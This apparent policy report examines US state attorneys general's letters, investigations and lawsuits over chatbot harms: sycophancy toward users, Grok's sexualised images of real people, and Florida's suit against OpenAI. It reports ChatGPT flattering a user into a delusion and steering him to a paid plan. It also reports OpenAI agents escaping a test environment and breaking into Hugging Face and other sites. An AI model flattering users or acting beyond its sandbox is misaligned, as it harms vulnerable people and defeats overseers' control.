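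| Incident logs and disclosure | Public logs, response times, complaint statistics, notices to affected users, reports on training data | Only with a narrower definition of "delusional" | The log, yes; what is missing from it, no |
| Recall | Withdrawal of a product whose dangerous outputs the company can't stem | Yes, if the model runs on its own servers | Yes |
| Warnings | A permanent warning on the screen where the user types | Yes, quickly | Yes, by looking |
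| Management | Safety decisions kept apart from revenue, named executives, performance targets for safety, policies on dark patterns, training for raters, protection for staff who raise concerns | Mostly | The names, yes; the rest mainly from inside |
| Children | No illegal outputs to child accounts, conversations suited to the user's age, a published protocol on alerting police, parents or clinicians | Partly, since the company must know who is a child | Partly, with test accounts |

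The warning is the easiest request to check and probably the least useful. ChatGPT already displayed a notice that it can make mistakes, and such a notice is unlikely to change the mind of someone who believes a chatbot is in love with them.

A company can quickly recall a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI, for example, pulled its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Meta, however, has published the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and can't retrieve copies that others have downloaded. The attorneys general didn't address this limitation.

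The bad definition causes the most trouble in the incident log. Whenever a developer detects sycophantic and delusional outputs, the attorneys general ask it to publish the specific changes it makes to training data and fine-tuning. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users constantly makes false statements, so no company could comply literally. Some of the other requests cover only "dangerous" or "potentially harmful" outputs, and limiting the log in the same way would have made it workable.

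The request to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" is too vague to test. Delaying a model costs money, so every release decision involves both revenue and safety. A testable version would ask companies to name an executive who can block a release and whose bonus doesn't depend on user growth. The next request, for named executives and safety targets, does part of this.

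The request about alerting the police asks each company to publish a protocol on "whether and when" it will report conversations about drugs, violence or self-harm, so a company could comply by announcing that it will never report them.

Outside audits would have helped the states most. Auditors with access could have checked the tests, the protections for children and whether the log was complete, and state officials could have read the results without first winning a dispute over documents.

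### What the companies said

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) says the coalition wanted companies to make commitments by 16 January and to meet with Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The companies said little in public, but they may have answered in private, since the letter gave email addresses for replies.

*Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) includes the fullest comment, from OpenAI. The company said it was reviewing the letter, shared the attorneys general's concerns, and was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real-world help. OpenAI was describing work already under way and did not agree to any of the sixteen requests. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, said it led the industry in making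 AI more accurate, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment, and Character Technologies did not respond to Friedman before publication.

No formal reply from any of the thirteen companies appears to have become public by the deadline. The attorneys general don't appear to have published a list of what each company had agreed to. That seems a wasted opportunity, because they had set the deadline publicly, and a simple table of companies and commitments would have taken almost no effort and put pressure on the silent ones.

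### What changed, and why

| Measure | When | Kind of change | Pressure that came first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta drops its policy on romantic role-play with children | August 2025, before the letter | Written policy | Questions from Reuters |
| OpenAI launches parental controls | September 2025 | Product-level | The August letter; a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide |
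| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for minors | October 2025 | Product-level | The August letter, private suits, a federal inquiry, a Senate bill |
| OpenAI adds principles for under-18s to its Model Spec | December 2025 | Promise, meant to guide training | All of the above, and possibly the December letter |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Product-level | Both letters, a multistate investigation, Florida's suit, many private suits |

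The parents' lawsuit was probably a stronger cause of OpenAI's parental controls than the August letter, though the letter from forty-four attorneys general may also have added pressure to act quickly. The parents sued one day after the letter, so the timing doesn't show which led to the controls. But the controls can alert a parent when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, which addresses the parents' complaint about suicide, whereas the letter was mainly about sexual conversations.

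The December letter is even less likely to have prompted the new principles in OpenAI's Model Spec. The company published them that same month and had probably been drafting them before the letter arrived. OpenAI also faced pressure from a lawsuit. Within days of the letter, Inside Investigator reported, the family of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of the son who killed her. The attorneys general had cited the same deaths in their letter.

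Evidence of changes to training is scarcer, and the best of it predates the December letter. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in April 2025 after users complained. In October it reported that a further update had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive mental-health conversations by 65 to 80%. The attorneys general wanted this kind of change, and OpenAI made it after working with clinicians and after months of press reports about users' delusions. Their letter came too late to have started this work, though it may have discouraged the company from easing off.

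ChatGPT for Teens is the measure most likely to have been influenced by state pressure, because by August 2026 the states had gone well beyond sending letters. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes it as a set of features with stronger guardrails and parental controls. OpenAI also lists "age-appropriate model protections" among its safeguards, which could mean a retrained model, a filter or a different set of instructions.

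### From letters to subpoenas

In June 2026 a coalition of forty-two attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena covered "model sycophancy" and the company's dealings with minors and the elderly, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). OpenAI had just filed confidentially to go public, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general had also signed the December letter, though they may not be from the same offices.

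OpenAI could decline the letter's request to publish its safety tests and policies, but the subpoena is binding and covers some of the same subjects. The public may learn less from the subpoena, however, because documents produced in an investigation often stay confidential.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October and California followed in November. OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. Having cited these measures, OpenAI has a strong reason to keep them while the suits last.

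Attorneys general have also taken some of the December requests to Congress, presumably because they no longer expected companies to grant them voluntarily. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), twenty-six of them asked for federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and safety decisions free of pressure to maximise profit. They were responding to an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public library of AI models.

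On 3 December 2026, a different group, made up of 21 state and local prosecutors, sent AI companies a narrower letter asking for five safeguards against gun violence, ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported. They want chatbots to withhold instructions for building untraceable guns. If a user asking about firearms shows violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to switch to a crisis protocol that the user can't undo by calling the conversation role-play. Anyone with a test account could check these two safeguards. The prosecutors also want companies to refer serious threats to police or mental-health crisis teams, and complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting police when users indicate a plan to harm others. The attorneys general had asked only for a protocol stating whether a company would do so.

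Character.AI was in bankruptcy when it, too, received that letter. In October, forty attorneys general had filed a notice in the case asking the court to protect children and consumers in any sale of the business or its assets, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). The assets include sensitive data from users' chats. The company had announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors as its own decision, and a buyer might drop the ban unless the court or the terms of the sale require keeping it.

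## Did state action curb Grok's sexualised images of real people?

In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's ability to undress people in photographs. It announced the main restrictions two days before California formally demanded that it stop, and nine days before thirty-five attorneys general wrote to it jointly. Foreign governments had been pressing xAI for more than a week before the announcement, and they probably did more than any American state to bring the restrictions about. The restrictions left large gaps, and reporters could still get such images from Grok in February. In November Virginia and Oregon sued, partly over what the company had told the public about the restrictions.

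### What Grok could do, and how often it did it

From December 2024, paying X users could tag Grok's account in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok would post the result as a public reply, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. X opened image generation to everyone a year later, and on 29 December 2025 it added a feature for altering real photos, The Independent reported. Anyone could then reply to a woman's holiday photo with an instruction such as "Remove her clothes", and Grok would post the altered picture where her friends and colleagues could see it.

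xAI had made a selling point of Grok's permissiveness. TechSpot dates its "spicy mode", designed to produce explicit content, to August 2025. Virginia later alleged that Grok's published system instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

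The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X from 29 December to 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million. The same method gave an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children.

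If the sorting was accurate, the first figure is precise, because a sample of that size leaves a margin of about 1% either way. The estimate for children is much rougher because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

The New York Times (2026) reported a lower total, at least 1.8 million, but it covered nine days and counted only images of women. A bigger problem for anyone using the CCDH figure is that the group did not examine the original photos or the users' prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. The 3 million therefore include pictures that people requested of themselves, and perhaps pictures of people who don't exist. Nobody has published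 a count of the non-consensual images. But even if 90% of the 3 million were harmless, Grok would still have posted 300,000 harmful ones.

### Who acted first

| Date | Governments | X and xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 December 2025 | | X lets users alter real photos with Grok |
| Early January 2026 | Regulators in Europe, India and elsewhere begin to act | X says it will punish users who make illegal content |
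| 8–9 January | | X limits the image feature to paying users |
| 14 January, morning in California | California announces an investigation | |
| 14 January, late | | X announces limits on editing images of real people |
| 16 January | California sends a cease-and-desist letter and asks for confirmation within five days | |
| 23 January | Thirty-five attorneys general send a joint letter | |

On 5 January the Consumer Federation of America (2026) urged state attorneys general to investigate, noting that regulators in India, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe had already begun to act. According to the news site Zeale, French ministers reported X to prosecutors, India's technology ministry demanded that X remove obscene material and report on its compliance, and Britain's communications regulator made "urgent contact" with the company. The European Commission announced an investigation,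 and Malaysia and Indonesia later banned Grok temporarily.

No state appears to have opened an investigation by the time X put the feature behind a paywall, a step Rankin describes as a response to the foreign governments. The paywall was a poor remedy because subscribers could still undress people in images, as Futurism pointed out, and the web version of Grok was still making graphic images for free.

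The restrictions of 14 January are harder to attribute. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) is time-stamped 9.50 a.m. in California, so the state's investigation was public by then. Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) reports that the company announced its limits "late on Wednesday", so the announcement came several hours later. X said that Grok's account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that Grok would also stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing wherever such images are illegal.

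California may have hastened that announcement. But working out which places forbid which images takes longer than adding a filter, so xAI had probably been preparing the second measure, a block that varies with local law, for some time. Such a block would also make sense for a company facing a dozen foreign regulators at once. Lawmakers and campaigners were also asking Apple and Google to drop the app, which would have hurt xAI everywhere. It seems very likely that X would have restricted the feature that month even if California had done nothing.

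### What California demanded

In his cease and desist letter, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that xAI stop creating or publishing sexually explicit images of minors or of people who had not consented, and stop helping anyone else to do so. He also demanded that it stop creating, or helping to spread, any image of a person who is or looks under 18 engaged in sexual conduct (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

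Bonta cited a Civil Code section on sexual deepfakes, Penal Code provisions on child sexual abuse images and on intimate images shared without consent, and the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a business practice that breaks another law as a separate violation.

The demand about helping others matters most because X had blamed users. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. AB 621, a California law in force since 1 January, had just made that defence harder. It lets public prosecutors sue companies that "recklessly aid and abet" the distribution of sexual deepfakes, without proving that the person shown suffered actual harm. A site that still hasn't complied after 30 days risks a $25,000 penalty for each violation, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).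 That is ten times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. A company that has received a letter describing the images would also struggle to argue that it didn't know the risk.

California's demands and X's promise differed. For adults, Bonta demanded an end to "sexually explicit" images, which probably doesn't cover a woman in a bikini. X had promised to stop bikini edits too, but its worldwide promise covered only Grok's account on X. In the separate Grok app, the block applied only where the law forbade the image. Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* reported that Grok was still producing images of people in bikinis on the evening of Bonta's letter. Those images may have broken neither California's demands nor the wording of X's announcement.

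A month later, Bonta told Reuters that he was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He said that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualised content. The five-day deadline had passed without immediate consequences for xAI. Bonta stressed that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done, which suggests that he was by then as interested in penalties as in a fix.

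### What the joint letter found still wanting

Thirty-five attorneys general signed the letter of 23 January, representing 31 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) and D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* both list the same 35 offices, but other official releases give lower counts. U.S. Virgin Islands Attorney General's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* gives 34. Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026) gives 33 and omits Delaware and South Dakota, which probably signed last, after some offices had drafted their releases. California, which had its own investigation under way, did not sign.

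Representatives of xAI had met some of the attorneys general days earlier, according to CNHI, a newspaper group. North Carolina's release acknowledged that the company's measures "appear to have reduced the number of sexualized images". So the letter can't have caused that reduction, and its purpose was to get xAI to finish the job. The signers complained that X had failed to act on people's requests to take images down, and that a paywall was no safeguard. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* quotes them as telling xAI that "you must do more than disable their use", meaning the tools. They asked how the company would:

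- make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse images;
- remove the images it had already produced;
- act against the users who had requested them;
- let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content.

The last request, to let account owners switch off editing, was the cleverest. A photo doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to an edit, and any rule about "revealing" clothing invites arguments over wording. The setting would avoid both problems. It would not protect someone whose photo another person had copied and uploaded, but it would have stopped the most common abuse, in which a stranger replied to a woman's own post.

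The federal Take It Down Act supported the request to remove old images. From May 2026, it would require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images on request. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still publicly available on X a week or more after it had identified them, a finding Oregon now cites against the company.

xAI's fullest later account of its safeguards came in November, when it answered the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits. In a statement quoted by Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, the company said that filters screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every result afterwards. It also said that it acts against offending accounts and notifies the police. Those points address the first and third requests. The statement contains nothing about clearing old images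 or about a setting to refuse edits, and gives no dates for the filters, so it is impossible to say whether the attorneys general had any part in them.

### Did the restrictions work?

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the most informative test, which came three weeks after X's announcement. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photos of themselves and others, all fully clothed, and asked it to put the people into sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person, according to tech360.tv.

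The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance in so few prompts, so it isn't evidence that Grok was fixed. The reporters also chose requests likely to expose a weakness, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users got such images. But a safeguard that fails most of the time, even after the user has said they want to humiliate someone, offers little protection.

Reuters tested the chatbot itself, after X had restricted Grok's public output. That explains how the attorneys general could see fewer images on X while reporters could still make them at will. Keeping the images out of public view helped, because much of the harm came from strangers and colleagues seeing them. It did not help people whose abusers never meant to publish the images. One of the four plaintiffs in a private suit in San José alleges that her father used Grok to turn photos of her as a minor into sexual images,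 which he did not share on X.

Evidence about images of children is thinner, partly because a tester can't lawfully produce such images to see whether the filter works. Oregon relies on the number of reports that xAI and X sent to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation, which rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The rise fits the state's case, but the companies file these reports themselves, the reports cover all suspected exploitation on their services, and better detection would also raise the number. The complaint's more damaging claim is that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had filed since the start of 2025 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

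No one appears to have repeated CCDH's count after the January restrictions. Sorting another 20,000 images would have shown how much the public posting of sexualised images had fallen. The states could have asked xAI for the data or paid for the count themselves.

### From letters to lawsuits

Few of the states that signed the joint letter had announced investigations when they sent it. Arizona was an exception, having announced its inquiry in January in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X's AI Chatbot*. Neither Arizona's investigation nor California's has a known outcome. KQED still listed Bonta's investigation as ongoing in August, and he does not appear to have sued or settled since.

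Virginia and Oregon, which both signed the joint letter, sued xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, and related companies on 23 November under their consumer-protection statutes. Virginia alleges that statements in X's January announcement about preventing revealing edits were "false, deceptive or misleading", because users could still make the images through the separate app and website. The attorneys general had quoted the announcement to xAI that month and said that the measures "may not have completely solved the issues", so the company will find it hard to claim that it was not warned.

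xAI can reply that it promised to restrict only Grok's account on X, and kept that promise. How a Virginia judge reads the announcement as a whole may decide that part of the claim. The states also allege that the company left out safeguards that are standard in the industry. According to Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), they are seeking "significant new protections", which could give them what the January letters did not, an order that the company has to obey.

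Other officials had acted earlier. Baltimore sued over the images in March, and Minnesota banned nudification technology in a law signed in May. xAI challenged that law in federal court before it took effect.

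## What do the state lawsuits against chatbot makers claim, and where do they stand?

At least twelve American states sued chatbot makers in 2026 over their products' conversations with users. The states mostly allege that the companies advertised their chatbots as safe, especially for children, while knowing that the chatbots sometimes encouraged suicide, violence and delusions. No court appears to have decided whether any of the companies broke the law. The main ruling so far settled only which court would hear Florida's case against OpenAI.

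### From Kentucky to California

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January, alleging that the company had misled parents and designed characters that draw children into emotional attachment. The later suits make similar complaints about ChatGPT.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April, according to *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026). He cited harm to children and a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. He opened a criminal investigation the same month, and on 1 June he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* quotes him as saying they should pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program".

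Florida sued less than eight weeks after announcing its investigation, and its evidence comes almost entirely from press reports, academic studies and other people's lawsuits. The states that subpoenaed OpenAI in June may end up with a stronger case. The forty-two-state investigation and New York's subpoena that month could yield test results and internal messages that Florida did not have, though neither forces OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

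Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI gave parents false assurances, collected children's data without proper consent, and used flattery and simulated emotion to make users dependent. They also dispute the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. Much of this resembles the states' case against Meta over social media, which ended in a settlement in August.

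Texas filed a suit of its own in October, and California sued OpenAI in November, calling it a public nuisance.

The Canadian province of British Columbia had gone to court in September. One of the mass shootings cited in Florida's complaint took place in the province, at Tumbler Ridge. A chatbot maker could not rely in a Canadian court on the First Amendment or on Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. A ruling there could show how far ordinary liability rules apply without those two defences.

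### What Florida alleges

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is 83 pages long and contains ten counts. Orlando Weekly noted that it opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-controls page and the slogan "Built with safety in mind", to which the state replies "Not so".

Florida first describes how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT. One advertising campaign showed ChatGPT helping run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A company post on LinkedIn told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The state says the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

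The complaint then lists people who came to harm. A Texas teenager died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine a supplement with an anti-anxiety drug. The complaint also says that before the Florida State shooting, ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions about how many victims would bring notoriety and when the student union was busiest.

Florida argues that ChatGPT's sycophancy was deliberate, because long conversations bring in subscriptions and training data. Allan Brooks's experience illustrates this theory. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography, and urged him to warn government agencies. It also told him that he needed the paid version to develop his theory, so he upgraded. A former OpenAI safety researcher later reviewed the chat logs and found that ChatGPT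 had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

Florida's claims about GPT-4o would be the most damaging part of its case if proven. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, cut safety testing from months to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Brooks used that model, as did four other people whose cases Florida describes.

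The evidence on teenagers is more mixed. Several of the studies concern companion or therapy chatbots in general, not ChatGPT in particular. The study behind the claim about addiction analysed teenagers' Reddit posts, which can show that some teenagers feel addicted, but not how many do or how much ChatGPT contributed.

### What Florida has to prove

| Theory | What the state must prove | What a court could order |
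| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive safety claims | A statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | An end to the claims; warnings; possibly an end to human-like language |
| Unfair design | The practice offends public policy and is unethical or substantially harmful | Age checks, limits on features that prolong chats, better testing before release |
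| Children's data | OpenAI knowingly collected personal data from under-13s without telling parents and getting their consent | Parental consent, and access for parents to what OpenAI holds |
| Negligence | OpenAI owed a duty of care and broke it, and this caused foreseeable harm | Damages, the only remedy Florida seeks on this count |
| Defective design | ChatGPT is a product, and is less safe than consumers expect or carries risks that outweigh its benefits | Damages, as above |
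| Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct harmed public health or the community at large | Money, and whatever steps would end the harm |
| Altman's personal liability | He took part in the unlawful conduct, or directed or controlled it | Penalties, and an order that binds him by name |

The deception claim is probably the easiest to win, at least over the LinkedIn post. A promise that teenagers are safe by default is specific enough to test, though a judge may dismiss a phrase such as "safety is core to our mission" as too vague to mislead anyone. Normally OpenAI could comply by deleting the post and adding a warning. But Florida also argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language falsely present it as human. If a judge agreed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model or change its instructions. An outsider could easily check the result, but it might not help much. Brooks came to harm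 because ChatGPT kept agreeing with him, which it could have done without using the word "I".

Unfairness is the better basis for changing the design. Florida says that the harm to consumers outweighs the benefits and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm. But ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and a list of terrible cases doesn't establish a rate of harm to weigh against the benefits. The claim is stronger for minors, where a court could order narrow fixes. For example, the state complains that OpenAI's parental controls work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's. A judge could require the link for every child's account, though OpenAI would then need a reliable way to tell which accounts belong to children.

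A separate count alleges that OpenAI's practices are unconscionable, which requires showing that users had no meaningful choice. The claim looks weak for adults, who can use a rival chatbot or not use one at all.

Florida's claim about children's data relies on the standards of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA covers services aimed at children and companies with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data, so the claim may depend on what OpenAI knew. Florida infers this knowledge from news coverage of preteens using chatbots and from the ease of entering a false date of birth. OpenAI can reply that knowing some users are ten is different from knowing which ones. If Florida wins on this claim, OpenAI would have to change how people sign up and what ChatGPT's memory feature stores about children, but not how the model answers.

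Negligence depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm. In a private suit over the Florida State shooting, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A user might have an innocent reason to ask about a building's busy hours or about a gun, but it looks much worse when the same user asks about both. A jury might therefore ask why OpenAI had no system that noticed. Damages would give the company a reason to build one, but Florida has not asked the court to order that under its negligence claim.

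The defective-design claim requires ChatGPT to be a product. Florida calls it one, but also calls it an "online service", because COPPA applies to online services. Lawyers can make inconsistent arguments in the alternative, though OpenAI will surely point out the tension. Florida also describes its safer alternative vaguely, as a chatbot without the harmful features. It could instead cite OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, which showed that a less sycophantic ChatGPT was feasible.

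Public nuisance is the broadest theory. Florida defines a nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health", which could cover almost any popular product that hurts some of its users. States used the theory against opioid makers with mixed results, and in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the company's conduct. The theory appeals to states because a judge who finds a nuisance has wide discretion over how to end it.

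Altman is a defendant in nine of the ten counts. The state devotes many pages to his character, going back to the start-up he ran before OpenAI, but his conduct there has little bearing on whether he is liable for ChatGPT. The allegation that he overruled the safety staff matters far more. If Florida proves it, a judge could name him in an injunction, and he would risk contempt if he disobeyed it. Altman lives in California, so he may first argue that a Florida court has no jurisdiction over him.

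### OpenAI's reply and the best arguments against the suits

OpenAI has said little publicly about the individual claims. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

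That last objection is reasonable, because if Florida wins an order against OpenAI alone, teenagers can move to a competitor with weaker protections, whereas a statute would bind every company. A column in the Miami Herald similarly argued that the federal government should take the lead, though it granted that Florida had raised important issues. The objection is weak against the deception claim, because every company must already avoid misleading consumers, but it is stronger against the unfair-design and nuisance claims, where a judge would in effect be writing safety rules for one company.

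OpenAI can also argue that the evidence is out of date. Several of the deaths involved GPT-4o, and by the time Florida sued, OpenAI's flagship model was GPT-5.5. A court could still punish past conduct, but the argument could weaken the case for an injunction, which is meant to stop something that is still happening. In its later request for an urgent order, Florida quoted a researcher's reaction to testing ChatGPT with accounts posing as teenagers: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." The remark dates from August 2025, a month before OpenAI launched parental controls.

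Florida has some newer evidence from May 2026, when a Mother Jones reporter simulated planning a mass shooting and ChatGPT recommended a rifle. The states could cheaply strengthen their cases by running such tests themselves, on the current model and with children's accounts, and repeating them before each hearing.

OpenAI may also raise a free speech defense. In the private suit, one victim's widow has already told the court that the First Amendment can't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

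### Why the choice of court matters

Florida sued OpenAI in Highlands County, a rural county where it says ChatGPT has thousands of users. OpenAI moved the case to a federal court in Fort Pierce, arguing that the claims about children's data rested on a federal law. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay (Mealey's, 2026, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*).

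Florida had prepared for this by stating in its complaint that it was suing only under Florida law and cited federal statutes merely to show what public policy requires. The federal court sent the case back to state court in September. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) gives two reasons. First, a state consumer-protection claim does not become federal just because the state relies on a breach of federal law to prove it. Second, the case did not fall under "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which federal law takes over a subject so fully that any claim about it counts as federal.

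The ruling decided very little about the merits, and OpenAI can still argue before the state judge that federal law overrides Florida's claims. But it leaves that judge to interpret Florida's statute, subject to appeal in the state's courts.

Florida had good reason to care which court heard its case, because it had done badly in federal court against other technology companies. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to send its case against Snap, the maker of Snapchat, back to state court. The judge also denied Florida a temporary injunction, finding the state's law on children's social media accounts probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). Florida also failed to move its case against Meta back to Florida from a federal proceeding in California that combined hundreds of suits, as Bloomberg Government's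 *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reported.

A defendant may prefer a combined proceeding because it means one judge, one set of document requests and consistent rulings. The eight states that sued in October, a month after Florida's win, all chose their own courts. OpenAI failed to move Florida's case, but that ruling doesn't bind federal judges elsewhere, so it could still try to move the others. Unless it succeeds, it will have to argue much the same case before nine judges under nine statutes, counting Florida's. One of those judges might order a change that OpenAI finds easier to make nationwide than in a single state. The prospect of nine separate cases also gives the company a reason to seek a single settlement.

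### Florida's request to stop new models

Less than three weeks after news of the ruling, on 28 September, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until trial. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what the state wants the court to do while the case is pending:

- stop OpenAI developing new models without independent guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
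- end the collection of data from under-13s without parental consent and other safeguards;
- stop OpenAI misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person;
- stop ChatGPT prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The requests about minors follow from the June complaint, and an official with a test account could check whether OpenAI had complied. Prolonging conversations is harder to define, because a chatbot should sometimes do it, for example by asking a voter which state they live in. A workable order might forbid unprompted offers to continue, at least on children's accounts.

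The ban on new models goes much further. Florida bases it largely on incidents in which OpenAI's agents got out of control, including the break-in at Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. These safety concerns are serious but have little to do with whether OpenAI deceived Florida consumers about a chatbot. Iowa's separate count on testing autonomous agents seems a more direct way to raise them.

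Florida's boldest argument is that OpenAI has already agreed to limits, because its leaders had publicly called for them. The state wrote that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", and Uthmeier invited Altman to join the state's request. But wanting rules for the whole industry is consistent with opposing an order that stops only OpenAI.

Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only with further safeguards, so Florida's motion can't have prompted the pause, though a court order could have made it harder to end. The court does not appear to have ruled, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation.

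### What a penalty could cost

Florida's statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state says that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in Florida are under 13. If the true number is 20,000, and the court counts one violation for each child whose data OpenAI collected without a parent's consent, the maximum penalty would be $200 million (20,000 × $10,000).

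At the end of 2024, ChatGPT was bringing in $1 billion a quarter, according to Orlando Weekly. At that rate, its revenue would cover the $200 million penalty in about eighteen days, and its revenue has grown since. Florida puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, over four thousand times the penalty.

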